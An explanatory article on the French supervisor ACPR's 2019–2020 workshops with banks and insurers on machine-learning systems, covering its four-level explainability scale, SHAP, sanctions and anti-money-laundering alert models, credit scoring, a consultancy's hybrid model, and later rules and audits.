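# Laurent Dupont and the French financial supervisor's workshops on AI in banks and insurers, 2019–2020

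## How the workshops came about and how they worked

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) is the French supervisor of banks and insurers. It operates with the Banque de France, the central bank, and its duties include protecting those firms' customers and fighting money laundering. According to the ACPR's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2020), ACPR staff held workshops between March 2019 and May 2020 with firms that had volunteered to show them their AI systems. All the systems used machine learning, which fits a model to data instead of following hand-written rules.

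Three members of the ACPR's Fintech-Innovation Hub wrote up the results in June 2020 in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020). The paper does not attribute findings to individual authors, so they belong to all three. The programme of a webinar organised in summer 2020 by the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research institute for finance, lists Laurent Dupont as a data scientist at the ACPR. He spoke on its round table, and Olivier Fliche, the head of the hub, gave the introduction. The ACPR also invited public comment on the paper, and Dupont alone signed the analysis of the replies in December 2020.

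### From a consultation to a call for volunteers

Fliche and Su Yang had already written a report on AI in finance, which the ACPR published in December 2018 and opened to comment until the end of February 2019. Dupont and colleagues give the replies as one reason for the workshops, writing that firms were "particularly eager for regulatory guidance".

The ACPR's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), an analysis of the 36 written responses, shows that most respondents opposed new rules. They were open to recommendations, or to an explanation of how existing rules apply to AI, but stayed very vague about which points needed explaining. Some thought algorithms could be explained, others thought they never fully could be, and none tried to define "explainable". That is a decent argument for workshops, since sitting down with firms in front of a working system may help when they cannot say in the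 abstract what they need from a supervisor.

It cannot have been the whole reason, though, because the Governor of the Banque de France had announced the experiments in January 2019, while the consultation was still open (ACPR, 2019, a review published that March). The ACPR's *Appel à candidatures* gave the aim as building, together with firms, a framework favourable to AI in supervised processes while making sure that those processes could be audited and explained. In *Explicabilité de l'IA en finance*, the slides for a talk in November 2020, Dupont (2020) listed preparing supervisors to inspect AI as a second aim, alongside its controlled development.

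In its March 2019 call for volunteers, the ACPR (2019) asked three questions. Can AI improve transaction monitoring, alongside or in place of fixed thresholds and rules? How, and on what conditions, can banks and insurers use it in the internal models that set their capital requirements? Can algorithms that advise customers or help sell to them take better account of the customer's interest, and how would anyone check that they do?

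The terms kept the workshops separate from supervision. The ACPR promised to take no supervisory action on the basis of the workshops, and firms could not claim that it had approved their algorithms or their business. Professional secrecy bound the officials who took part, but the ACPR kept the right to publish the main lessons without naming anyone. These terms presumably made it easier for firms to be frank, but they also limit what a reader can do with the results. Dupont and colleagues state that their descriptions are in no way an evaluation of the algorithms, and outsiders cannot identify the firms to check their figures. The ACPR had also asked for systems that were in operation or well advanced, and firms probably volunteered ones they were pleased with.

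### What happened in a workshop

For each topic, the ACPR planned one in-depth study lasting at most three months and lighter studies, based mainly on interviews, of two or three other firms. Each of its teams was to have one or two coordinators from the hub, a data scientist from the Banque de France and one or two specialists in the topic.

The team interviewed each firm about its algorithm and the difficulties of explaining and governing it. The main workshops also had a technical phase, in which data scientists from both sides compared methods and tools. According to the French original of *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), this phase ended with experiments and an analysis of the firm's code. The supervisor could therefore examine these algorithms much more closely than through a questionnaire.

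The first workshop, on money laundering and terrorist financing, began in April 2019. The ACPR (2019) reported in its May review that the Banque de France and Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, took part alongside the chosen firm. Under the call, any Tracfin staff were to come from its strategic analysis unit, which is not involved in supervision.

Not everything went to plan. The last workshop should have finished in September 2019, and the work went on until the following May. Candidates for the topic of internal capital models offered credit models instead. The two are related, since a bank can use credit scores to build the risk classes from which it calculates its capital, but the ACPR's question about capital models got only an indirect answer. The 2020 paper describes five cases:

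- A banking group was developing a neural network to sort alerts about payments that might involve people or companies on sanctions lists.
- Another banking group used a model to find suspicious transactions, alongside its rule-based software.
- A banking group built scoring models for consumer and business credit.
- A consultancy offered banks a platform for building models that estimate how likely a borrower is to default.
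- An insurer pre-filled home insurance quotes for people who already held another of its policies.

The financial-crime cases involve two different banks. The authors don't name any firms, so the bank with the credit models could be either of these or a third.

### Four criteria

Dupont and colleagues judge an AI system by four criteria, and they warn that a firm usually cannot maximise all of them at once.

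*Data treatment* covers the data that a firm feeds to the algorithm, any processing before training, and any correction of the results afterwards. For example, a firm might remove a protected variable before training. That example has aged, as the ACPR (2026) points out in a discussion paper on fairness that AI models can reconstruct the information that such variables hold. *Performance* means both how well a model predicts and how well it serves the business. The authors argue that sales revenue is probably the wrong measure for an algorithm that helps to sell insurance, because it could introduce the conflicts of interest that the rules exist to prevent.

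Three things can undermine a model's *stability*. The first is drift, the decline in performance as new data diverge from the training data. The second is failure on cases unlike any in the training data. The third is retraining, the usual remedy for drift, because the new version may give a different answer to the same application. A firm that has to reproduce an old decision then needs the old model, so the authors recommend archiving every version.

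The last criterion is *explainability*, which they think most distinguishes AI from older business processes. They give it far more space than the other criteria.

### Four levels of explanation

The authors grade explanations by depth on four levels: observation, justification, approximation and replication. To see how these differ, suppose that a bank decides on loans with a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and the second is whether the monthly repayment would exceed 35% of the applicant's income. The bank refuses the loan if either answer is yes and otherwise lends. It therefore refuses an applicant with a clean record who earns €2,000 a month and asks for a loan that would cost €800 a month, or 40% of income.

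*Level 1, observation*, tells the reader what the algorithm is for and what goes in and comes out. Here it could be one sentence: the bank uses a decision tree that looks at payment history, income and the size of the repayment. (In the English version of the paper this level answers the question "How does the algorithm work?", which is also the question for level 3. The French has "What does the algorithm do?", which makes better sense.)

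*Level 2, justification*, gives the reason for a result, for example that the bank refused a loan because the repayment would take 40% of the applicant's income, above its 35% limit. A justification can also include a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. In this example, the bank would have agreed to repayments of €700 a month.

*Level 3, approximation*, describes how the model behaves in general, often by inference from its results. An analyst might run thousands of applications through the tree and conclude that missed payments and heavy repayments account for the refusals. This is hardly necessary for a tree with two questions, but it may be the best method available for a model that combines the votes of hundreds of trees. The analyst can still miss a branch that few applicants reach.

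*Level 4, replication*, is meant to prove that the algorithm works correctly. Someone reads the code line by line, examines all the data and the model's parameters, and reproduces the algorithm's behaviour exactly. This does not require understanding everything about how it works, which may be impossible for a deep neural network. Some of the firms the ACPR met had done something similar while designing their systems, by writing the same algorithm in two or three programming languages.

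Dupont and colleagues assign levels to explanations rather than to models, so the same model can be explained at different levels. In their example, a bank that uses a decision tree could describe every branch, or it could say only that it uses a tree and list the inputs. The second explanation would be enough where the details need not, or must not, be disclosed.

### SHAP

For models too large to read, data scientists in three of the five cases used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input variables. In an invented example, a credit model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 20%, because of a missed payment and a large loan. The estimate would be 16% with only the missed payment and 12% with only the large loan. The missed payment therefore adds 6 points if counted first (from 10 to 16) and 8 if counted second (from 12 to 20), and SHAP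 assigns it the average, 7 points. The loan adds either 2 or 4 points, so it gets 3. The two contributions add up to the 10-point difference between this applicant and the average.

With more variables, there are many more orders to average over, which takes more computation. The result also describes only the model, so 7 points for a missed payment does not mean that missing a payment causes people to default. More worryingly, Dupont and colleagues add that an adversary can build a discriminatory model whose SHAP explanations look as reassuring as those of an unbiased one.

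### Who is asking, and what could go wrong

According to the authors, the level of explanation a firm should aim for depends mainly on the audience and on the risk of handing part of a human process to an algorithm. A customer needs a simple explanation, the staff who monitor the system need to know whether it does its job, and an auditor needs technical detail that is faithful to the model.

They apply this to an insurer whose system proposes compensation for claims. The customer gets level 1, because the only risk is dissatisfaction. Staff who check the process every day get level 2, because the insurer could breach its contracts or lose money, and an auditor gets level 3 for the same risks. Level 1 looks too low for the customer, because somebody who has just received a disappointing offer wants to know why. At least one reply to the consultation made this objection and asked for level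 2.

### What the consultation made of the scale

Dupont (2020) reports in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* that the ACPR received 26 written replies from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, professional associations and academic institutes, and that its staff held about ten telephone interviews. The replies averaged 18 pages, and nearly all covered all 23 questions. Dupont attributes the small number of replies to the breadth of the questionnaire and concedes that the ACPR should have made it clearer that partial replies were welcome. His list of respondents includes no consumer group, which matters for a scale that is partly about what to tell consumers. For instance, some suppliers and firms doubted that customers would accept counterfactual explanations, but they were guessing at customers' views.

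Respondents broadly accepted the four levels, but many could not see where level 2 ends and level 3 begins, because a justification is often just a simplified extract from a deeper analysis. They have a point, since even in the small tree above, giving the reason for the refusal requires knowing which branch the application went down. The two levels are easier to distinguish by who the explanation is for than by the method used to produce it.

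They saw level 4 as different from the other levels, and closer to an audit trail or a test of correct programming than to an explanation. Some feared it would lead supervisors to demand a supplier's code without helping the people affected to understand anything. Others questioned whether the levels form a ranking, and nearly everyone wanted worked examples.

Several respondents noted that some explanatory methods rely on highly improbable data points, or give radically different explanations for two nearly identical cases. The scale does not address this problem, so such an explanation could pass for level 3 and still be worthless. Dupont agreed with the respondents that the robustness of explanations should be tested separately.

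### Dupont's later work

In his November 2020 slides, Dupont treated explaining a model after the fact as a last resort. He said a firm should first build a model that performs well, then look for an interpretable one that performs about as well. Failing that, it should try to improve the interpretable model using a challenger model (a second model built for comparison), and then consider a hybrid. Whatever it chooses, it should publish the performance of the best interpretable model it found.

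The ACPR's next experiment, a contest in June and July 2021, dealt with the situation this advice tries to avoid. Dupont (2022) describes it in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*. Four banks supplied models that predict defaults on loans to individuals, and the ACPR hid them behind an interface. Teams of professionals and students could submit applications and see the predicted risk, but had to explain how the models behaved without seeing them or their training data. SHAP was the most prominent method. Dupont attributed its appeal to easy installation and readable charts, noted how much computation it needed, and quoted a researcher's objection that Shapley values, the mathematics behind it, are "not a natural solution to the human-centric goals of explainability". By then he also thought that it was often impossible in practice to avoid black boxes altogether.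 He reprinted the four levels with their definitions unchanged, so they still overlapped.

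## Two banks' systems for sanctions and money-laundering alerts

Banks must freeze the assets of people and organisations on official sanctions lists and make sure that no funds reach them. This is an obligation of result, so a payment that reaches a listed person is a breach even if the bank took care. Banks must also look for transactions that don't fit what they know about a customer, and report suspicious ones to Tracfin. Dupont and colleagues class this as an obligation of means, which requires a proper effort but not that the bank catch every case. In 2020 neither set of rules had provisions specific to AI.

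Sanctions alerts are also easier for a bank to check than money-laundering alerts, because an analyst can compare a payment with a sanctions list, and no such list exists for money launderers.

### The first bank: sanctions alerts

The first bank already used commercial software that compared payment messages with the lists and raised an alert when it found a possible match. First-level analysts worked through the alerts with a decision grid and passed on any they could not resolve. Second-level analysts could then release the payment, reject it or refer the case to the authority in charge of asset freezes.

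The bank was developing a neural network to sort these alerts. The network sent the most sensitive ones straight to second-level analysts and left the others in the ordinary queue. Its inputs included the phonetic distance between names, the parts of an address and the meaning of free-text fields. It received only alerts, so it could not catch a listed person the software had missed.

The first-level workload fell by about 10% on average, while second-level analysts had slightly more alerts to handle. Dupont and colleagues attributed that increase to the model's better expertise, presumably because it escalated alerts that first-level analysts would have cleared by mistake. It may also have escalated some harmless ones, but the paper has no figures to check this. Because the increase was so small, most of the alerts the model escalated would probably have reached the second level anyway.

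The model was slightly overfitted, meaning that it did a little better on its training data than on new data. The authors saw no business risk in this because if the model failed to recognise a sensitive alert, the alert stayed in the queue and people dealt with it as before. That seems right, but only because this model never closed an alert by itself.

The project was still in research and development at the time of the workshop, so these results do not come from an established system. The authors advised against requiring approval from too many departments at that stage, even on such a sensitive subject, because it could keep the project from ever reaching production.

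### Keeping people in reserve

Some first-level analysts continued to label messages in parallel with the model, partly to supply training data. The network was trained on analysts' decisions, so each alert it removed from their workload meant one fewer new decision to train on.

The other purpose was to catch false negatives, cases the model should have flagged but did not. Dupont and colleagues warn that when an algorithm replaces first-level analysts, no human may see the transactions it passes over, and the bank can no longer tell how many it misses. The danger was smaller at this bank because people still handled every alert the model did not flag. But the parallel labels gave the bank an independent check on the model, which would be most useful after a major change in payment patterns.

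The bank also had to plan for the model breaking down, which would send all the alerts back to the first-level analysts. A team cut to 90% of its former size would then face about 11% more work than it could handle. The obligation of result would still apply, so the authors say the bank must make sure its staff can take back the full load without a drop in quality. This limits the savings, because the bank can give the freed analysts other work but cannot safely let them go or allow their skills to fade.

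Going back to the old process is fairly simple when the model is a separate component, as it was here. When a model has changed the process more deeply, the fallback is more complicated and itself needs validation. Dupont reports that respondents to the consultation suggested switching to a simpler and more stable model, or to a human team that would work more slowly but keep the service running.

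### The second bank: suspicious transactions

The second bank's software scored every transaction with preset rules. Transactions above one threshold went to first-level analysts in the branches, and those above a higher threshold went to the second-level analysts who dealt with Tracfin. The rules missed a sizeable share of the transactions that staff had reported on their own initiative, giving them a score of zero.

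Dupont and colleagues explain that the bank trained a model on examples drawn about half from validated manual reports and the rest from the software's alerts. The model scanned all transactions alongside the rules. It used information that the rules left out, such as the customer's wealth and how long they had been with the bank. A high score raised an alert only if the rules had raised none on that client in the previous three months. The alert went directly to a second-level analyst.

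This gave the second-level analysts more work. The bank responded with another AI project to move some of the software's alerts from the second level to the first.

A monitoring tool tracked the model's inputs and the distribution of its scores from the day it went live. Retraining was automatic, and the bank said that an update took no more than two or three days from training to production, much less time than reconfiguring the rules. That speed helps when launderers change their methods, but retraining added no new variables, so the model would still miss a method that left no trace in the existing ones. The team thought it was too early to say whether the model would drift more often than the rules needed adjusting.

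### What a doubled reporting rate leaves out

The bank's main measure of performance was the reporting rate, the share of alerts that led to a suspicion report. This rate doubled after the bank introduced the model. The invented figures below show what we can and cannot infer from that increase. For simplicity, every report in them is correct and concerns a different case of laundering.

| | Alerts | Reports | Reporting rate | Missed if there are 200 cases | Missed if there are 2,000 cases |
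|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 150 | 1,950 |
| Rules and model | 1,250 | 125 | 10% | 75 | 1,875 |
| Rules with stricter thresholds | 400 | 40 | 10% | 160 | 1,960 |

With the model, the bank misses either 75 cases or 1,875, depending on how much laundering there is, but its reporting rate is 10% either way. In the last row, the bank doubles its reporting rate by ignoring weaker alerts, and it misses more laundering than before.

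The second bank's model instead added alerts on clients the rules had not flagged, so the doubled rate is decent evidence that it found cases the rules had missed. However, the model had learned partly from manual reports, so it may have flagged some clients whom branch staff would have reported anyway. A suspicion report also does not prove wrongdoing. BoursoBank, a French online bank, told a conference held by the ACPR (2026) that it closely tracks how many of its reports go on to the public prosecutor. That is a more demanding test, though it does not cover cases the bank never flags.

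### The dispute over parallel human work

Unlike the first bank, the second had nobody labelling transactions in parallel to look for false negatives. It argued that any useful sample would be too large. That argument is convincing for a random sample. If one unflagged transaction in 10,000 were suspicious, analysts would have to review about 300,000 to find 30.

Two other options would have taken less work. The bank could have lowered the threshold for alerts, or regularly sent analysts a fixed number of the most suspicious transactions below it. It thought that either would still create too much work. That objection is harder to accept for the second option, since the bank would choose the number and could start with 20 a month. A better objection is that such a sample would contain only transactions close to the threshold, and would not reveal laundering that the model scored as ordinary.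 The bank also pointed out that some false negatives depend on facts that are not in its data, although a human reviewer with the same data would probably miss those too.

Respondents to the consultation were also divided. According to Dupont, several valued parallel work as a continuous check on the algorithm and a way for people to keep up their skills on cases they would otherwise stop seeing. One respondent objected that it is expensive and sometimes impractical, for instance when the tool people used before no longer exists. This respondent would use it while building a model but not for continuous re-evaluation.

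Launderers adapt, so a model that missed few cases in its first month may miss many a year later, and the usual monitoring might not show it. Dupont and colleagues recommend tracking the number of alerts that reach the second level and the share that turn out to be false, but both figures cover only cases the model flagged. Continuing human review of even a small sample of unflagged cases after launch therefore seems worthwhile. This is much easier to arrange at a bank like the first, where the model sorts a limited number of alerts and an analyst can check each one against a list.

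### Do analysts need the model's reasons?

Analysts at the first bank did not need to know why the model had escalated an alert. Their job was to compare the alert with the sanctions lists, and the model's reasons had no bearing on whether the names matched. Explanations were useful mainly to the people evaluating the model, who wanted to understand which of the analysts' habits it had learned.

Second-level analysts at the other bank had a harder task, because they had to decide whether a pattern of behaviour was suspicious without a triggered rule that could have given them a starting point. They used explanations to support their decisions to drop or confirm an alert. The data scientists worked with tables of SHAP values, which show how far each variable pushed a score up or down. These tables did not suit compliance staff, so the bank held workshops with them and then built a graphical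 interface that presented the same values in a form they could use. The bank planned to give auditors both kinds of explanation, together with documentation.

Of these two tasks, Dupont and colleagues proposed explanation levels only for the first, the handling of asset-freeze alerts:

- Level 1 (observation) for the second-level analyst who examines the alert.
- Level 2 (justification) for the controller who monitors the algorithm.
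- Level 3 (approximation) for the auditor.

They gave the analyst the lowest level because they assumed that the algorithm does not change how the analyst works and so adds no risk. That assumption is doubtful, because an analyst who knows that the model has flagged an alert as sensitive may well treat it differently. The same paper warns that people may follow an algorithm's errors, for which nobody will blame them, rather than take responsibility for contradicting it.

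Some respondents to the consultation wanted level 3 for these analysts, and one wanted level 4 (replication). They argued that explanations of individual alerts would help analysts trust the model and concentrate on the variables it highlighted. But under the paper's definitions, explaining a single result is level 2, so part of this disagreement may come from the unclear boundary between levels 2 and 3.

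Concentrating on the highlighted variables could also be a mistake, and French banks still differ on whether to explain alerts to analysts. BoursoBank told the ACPR conference in June 2026 that it does not tell analysts which variables raised an alert, so as not to bias their analysis. Nickel, which offers payment accounts, wants to be able to explain results to analysts as well as to auditors and regulators. BoursoBank's approach gives the bank a more independent second opinion, but analysts who don't know why the model raised an alert may overlook what it found. A bank could test both approaches by giving explanations to only half of its analysts and comparing their decisions. Alternatively, it could show the explanation after the analyst has formed a first view.

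### Rules and supervision in 2025 and 2026

AI is now much more common in this field. In October 2025 the ACPR's *Atelier « Lutte contre le blanchiment et le financement du terrorisme (LCB-FT) »* (2025) reported that the most frequent use was to rank alerts in order to eliminate those unlikely to lead to a closer examination. BoursoBank has a model of this kind. Unlike in the first bank's system, an alert that this model wrongly dismisses does not stay in anybody's queue. The bank finds the mistake only if someone reviews a sample of the dismissed alerts, so the case for parallel human work is stronger than it was in 2020.

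European law will soon require human review of some decisions, but perhaps not this one. Article 76 of the anti-money-laundering regulation that the European Union (2024) adopted, which is due to apply from July 2027, restricts AI systems to data that the bank gathered under the regulation's customer-check rules. It also requires "meaningful human intervention" in three kinds of decision:

- whether to start, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer
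- whether to carry out an occasional transaction
- whether to increase or reduce the checks on a customer

This list doesn't explicitly include dismissing an alert, although one could argue that doing so amounts to reducing the checks on a customer. The two models from the workshops would cause little difficulty, because one sorted alerts, the other raised them, and people made the decisions.

Banks nevertheless have a legal reason to worry about false negatives. ACPR and Tracfin's non-binding *Lignes directrices conjointes de l’Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2025) cite a 2013 decision in which the ACPR's sanctions committee held that failing to detect an unusual transaction, and therefore to analyse it, is a breach in itself. An obligation of means thus gives a bank less protection than the term suggests. Under the guidelines, the person in charge of a bank's anti-money-laundering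 system should also have its scope, settings and detection scenarios readily available.

The ACPR's advice on running the models has changed little since the workshops. In its October 2025 presentation, the ACPR said that firms must constantly monitor a model's performance so that they can retrain it when it drifts, and that business staff must take part in the model's governance.

For sanctions, the ACPR applies European Banking Authority guidelines that took effect on 30 December 2025. They call for regular tests of the screening system, including its calibration, the accuracy of its lists and the speed with which it suspends a transaction. In such tests, a bank can measure false negatives directly by feeding in misspelt versions of listed names and counting how many the system misses. A bank can also invent test cases for money laundering, but only for methods it already knows.

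The supervisor can also search for what banks have missed. Its inspectors use LUCIA, a tool based on a neural network that groups customers by risk profile and looks for weak signs of risk in their transactions. The ACPR wrote in July 2024 that LUCIA can assess the performance of banks' anti-money-laundering models by analysing large volumes of transactions. For a bank like the second, this provides an outside check that a reporting rate cannot. The check is partial, because LUCIA depends largely on data from the bank, and laundering that both LUCIA and the bank's system miss stays hidden.

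## Credit scores at a bank and a hybrid model from a consultancy

The ACPR meant its second workshop to cover the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. With a supervisor's permission, it can base the amount on its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. If those estimates are too low, the bank holds too little capital.

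The banking group and the consultancy that volunteered brought lending models rather than capital models, so the workshop gives only indirect evidence on the latter. The bank scored new applications, while the consultancy's platform could also estimate the risk of default on existing loans. According to Dupont and colleagues, the problem in both cases was that traditional models were easy to audit but predicted rather poorly, and supervisors' demands for stability and explanations discouraged banks from trying more complex ones.

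### The bank: a loan for household equipment

The bank presented models for business credit, used cars and household equipment. Suppose that someone wants to buy a washing machine on credit. The bank aims to answer in less than five minutes, and the application goes through three stages:

1. Fixed rules check such things as the applicant's age and existing debts.
2. A model calculates a credit score.
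3. A member of staff looks at the result and can override it, whether the score is high or low.

The rules count for more than the score in the final decision, which limits both the harm from a bad score and the benefit of a better one.

Most of the bank's new models used gradient tree boosting. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, training each one to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their results. One small tree is easy to read, but a person can't tell from reading a long series of them how the model will treat a given applicant. The team had also tried support vector machines, an older machine-learning method that needed too much computing power, and neural networks, which it judged unsuitable for the task.

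The model's inputs included details of the applicant and the loan, the bank's own records of customers' behaviour, scores from credit bureaus and the central bank's files on payment problems. One aim was to rely less on the credit bureaus. The bank's data scientists thought machine learning was valuable partly because it could use new kinds of data. This makes the results harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have come from the extra data, and a traditional model could perhaps have used some of it too.

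### What the new scores gained

The bank used the Gini score to measure how well its models ranked borrowers. A model that ranks them at random scores 0, and one that puts every future defaulter below every borrower who will repay scores 100%. Given one borrower of each kind, a model with a score of 40% ranks the pair correctly 70% of the time, and each extra point adds half a percentage point to that figure.

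The household-equipment model gained a few points over its traditional predecessor. The largest gain among the team's models was 23 points, but that model had started from a weak base, so the figure is a poor guide to what a bank with decent models could expect. Dupont and colleagues write that even a gain that seems marginal generally reduces expected credit losses significantly. This is plausible for a large lender, although they give no amounts.

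The bank also set a minimum Gini score for all its lending models and a higher one for models with a regulatory use. Most of the rebuilt models could reach the lower minimum overall, but they predicted too poorly to reach it for some groups, such as young applicants. A likely reason is that young people have short credit histories, which give the bank less information about them.

None of these lending scores was in production yet. The bank ran them alongside the traditional model it still used, and said it had too little experience to judge how stable they were or how often they would need updating. The parallel run also could not show whether the applicants the bank turned down would have repaid, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

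### Checking and explaining the score

Before a new score could go live, its developers had to send all the source code and technical documentation to a separate validation team. The validators did not just read the file. They re-ran the code that trained and tested the model, to check the results and question the methods. In the parts of the group where lending scores fed into capital models, the parent company's risk committee also had to approve the strategy, for example whether to keep risk constant or reduce it. The file then went to the European Central Bank (ECB) if its approval was necessary. (Elsewhere, the paper says that every new model had to go to the risk committee, so it isn't clear how much of this applied to the washing machine.)

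To explain the scores, the bank compared SHAP with LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar cases. It chose SHAP, which was easy to apply and could explain both single decisions and the model as a whole. SHAP's explanations were also the closest to those of the traditional model, a logistic regression. This is a questionable advantage, because if the new model predicts better by finding different patterns, faithful explanations of it should sometimes differ from those of the traditional model.

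The model's developers and the people monitoring it were the first to use these explanations. Later, the bank wanted to give them to the staff who decide whether to confirm a refusal. It was also studying counterfactual explanations, but the trees sometimes split applicants at points that make little sense to a person, such as an age of 23.5.

### The consultancy: complex models that improve a simple one

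The consultancy avoided much of this difficulty by using complex models only during design. Its clients received a hybrid of a logistic regression and a few rules. A logistic regression gives each characteristic of a borrower a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. It is easy to understand, but it may miss cases where two characteristics together matter much more than their separate weights suggest.

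Dupont and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. The consultancy checks the data and corrects problems.
2. It builds a logistic regression as the reference model.
3. It trains challenger models, typically neural networks or random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Several hundred compete, and the best one sets the standard.
4. It finds the groups that the reference model misjudges. In the case the ACPR studied, 20% of the population accounted for 80% of the error.
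5. It uses SHAP and LIME to show what drives the challengers' decisions.
6. An expert, usually from the risk department, turns the differences into simple rules for the misjudged groups.
7. The consultancy adds the rules to the regression, and the client decides which ones to keep.

In an invented example, an applicant became self-employed last year and has almost reached her overdraft limit. The bank lends if the estimated risk of default is below 10%. For someone with neither characteristic, the regression gives a risk of 3%. It multiplies the odds of default by 1.5 for recent self-employment and by 2 for the overdraft, which brings her risk to about 8.5%, so the bank would lend.

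The challengers estimate a risk of about 20% for people with both characteristics, which matches the records of past loans. One possible reason is that a nearly exhausted overdraft is a much worse sign in someone whose income is irregular. The expert therefore writes a rule that sets the risk at 20% for anyone with both characteristics, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank can explain the decision to her without having to explain a neural network. It gives the regression's reasons and adds that she belongs to a group for which the rule raises the estimate.

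Some rules may reflect chance, because with hundreds of models and many possible groups, some differences in the training data will vanish in the next year's loans. The consultancy found that the rules did not make the model less robust as long as they applied only to the groups in question. It wanted to monitor those groups more often than banks usually check their credit models, and its early studies suggested updating the whole model every six months. A client could also drop a rule, for instance if the data behind it were unreliable.

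### The consultancy's figures

The consultancy reported that its method typically raised the Gini score by about 5% and revenue by about 50% with the same risk appetite. These are a supplier's figures for its own product. The paper does not make clear whether the 5% means percentage points, or which loans the revenue figure covers. A bank that ranks borrowers better can accept more of them without more defaults, so some increase in revenue is plausible. But 50% is a large increase for such a modest improvement in ranking, and it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere without seeing the calculation.

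The consultancy's measures of success also included a reduction in the expected losses that internal models calculate. For a supervisor, a lower estimate is an improvement only if it is also more accurate.

The paper does not report the gap in accuracy between the hybrid and the best challenger. That would have been the most useful figure, because it would show how much accuracy the client gives up for a model people can read.

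### What the client still needs from its supplier

The final model is simple enough for a client to run without the consultancy. The consultancy was also developing a platform where clients could review every stage of the design. Dupont and colleagues thought this made dependence on the supplier manageable, and warned banks against buying a finished model they could not rebuild.

The bank remains responsible for validating the model and its data, so it needs people who understand the method. Without them, it could go on using last year's rules but would struggle to find new ones when its customers changed. According to Dupont, respondents to the consultation warned that a bank's own team may be unable to replicate or even refresh a model after receiving all the code and data. They also worried that a supplier might use one client's data or business rules to build a product for its competitors.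 One respondent saw an advantage in outsourcing, arguing that specialised suppliers invest more in research and attract the best scientists.

### When staff override the score

Staff could override the result in both cases, and users of the hybrid model had to give a reason. Respondents disagreed about whether overrides help. Some thought that people should always keep their own judgement and that firms should encourage them to question the algorithm. Another respondent said that advisers who deal with customers remotely are no better than AI at judging risk, and that an analysis had shown that the advisers' overrides led to riskier decisions.

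That evidence is relevant but not conclusive. Loans that staff approve despite a low score will default more often than average, even if the staff choose well. A fairer test compares the default rate on these loans with the rate the model predicted. If the model predicted that 15% would default and only 9% do, the staff knew something that was missing from the model. Refusals despite a high score are harder to judge, because the bank never sees whether those applicants would have repaid.

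Dupont and colleagues also warn that staff may give explanations unrelated to the factors behind the model's result. In the invented case above, an account manager might find the overdraft awkward to discuss and say instead that the loan was too large. The applicant might then ask for a smaller loan and be refused again. The bank would also be less likely to discover a faulty rule, since nobody outside the bank would know the rule had played a part.

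The paper's simple remedy is to stop people from choosing or wording the explanations. This works when staff follow the model. When an employee overrides it, an explanation of the model can't give the employee's real reason for the decision. The bank should therefore record that reason separately from the explanation of the model's output.

### Auditing from inside and outside

Dupont and colleagues propose that auditors analyse an AI system's code, data and documentation, which should follow a standard format if possible. Auditors would also test the system from the outside with explanation methods, benchmark data and challenger models of their own. For a credit model, an auditor might submit invented applications that differ only in income, or train a second model and look at the applicants for whom the two models give different results.

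The authors admit that this would demand a lot of a supervisor. A bank may spend several years and employ dozens of people on a single credit model, and each bank organises its data differently. When supervisors inspected models at the time, they checked whether the results were consistent with the rules and did not build an alternative.

Several respondents accepted benchmark data for a firm's internal audits but objected to the supervisor using them. They argued that the comparison would be unfair if the supervisor's data covered more borrowers or a longer period than the bank's, and that the supervisor should instead assess whether the bank had built the best model it could from the data it had. That test may be fair to the bank's data scientists, but it is a poor way to judge a capital model, because a bank with bad data could pass it and still underestimate its losses.

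Another respondent thought it unlikely that an auditor's quickly built challenger would outperform a model that a bank had developed over months. The auditor learns little if the challenger does worse, but if it does better, the bank has to explain why. The consultancy's work also suggests that which model performs better overall matters less than the groups on which the two disagree, and even a mediocre challenger can help find those groups.

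The Tech Sprint, the ACPR's 2021 contest on hidden credit models, tested the outside approach. In slides for its fintech forum that year, the ACPR (2021) listed slow responses from the models, poor test data and the limits of the explanation tools among the obstacles. One model had 322 input variables but turned out to use only 14, including the customer's age, the length of the banking relationship and several measures of account activity. A short document from the bank could have saved the teams much of the work of identifying them.

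The teams produced some usable explanations. One, written for consumers, explained a favourable opinion by the purpose of the loan and three months without a particular kind of problem on the current account. But the teams found it very difficult to detect which algorithm had trained a model, and even harder to detect its detailed settings. One participant concluded that the pure black-box approach was limited, and that business experts and data scientists should be present when a model is explained. The contest supports the paper's view that auditors need inside access as well as outside tests.

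### Machine learning in capital models

The 2020 paper proposes level 4 (replication) for the team that validates models used to calculate capital, and level 2 (justification) for the board that approves them. The bank partly met level 4 by re-running the code. Some respondents agreed with level 4 for validators of regulatory scores but thought it excessive to require it for every lending score, and suggested level 3 (approximation) for routine control.

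Respondents were split over whether banks should use machine learning in capital models. Some would allow it to make the predictions if the bank defined its scope, justified the choice of algorithm, improved on the existing model's accuracy and could keep the new model stable. They also wanted an audit trail that made its behaviour understandable. Others would use machine learning only to help build a conventional model, for example by finding new variables or rules. The consultancy's hybrid is an example of this more cautious approach, and the firm was already considering something similar for capital models.

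Banks must report significant changes in their capital models to the supervisor, and retraining a model may count as one. Dupont and colleagues thought the existing policy was adequate for this, since banks already recalibrate traditional models on new data and have to judge whether the change is significant. Respondents agreed, but wanted the old and new versions to run in parallel during a change. Some would also exclude models that keep learning during use wherever a supervisor has to approve the model in advance. That seems sensible, because such a model might soon differ from the one the supervisor approved.

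European authorities have since moved towards conditional acceptance. In 2021 the European Banking Authority published a discussion paper on machine learning in banks' internal credit-risk models. According to a summary by the consulting firm Management Solutions (2021), problems with data and explainability generally already existed in these models, but machine learning could make them worse.

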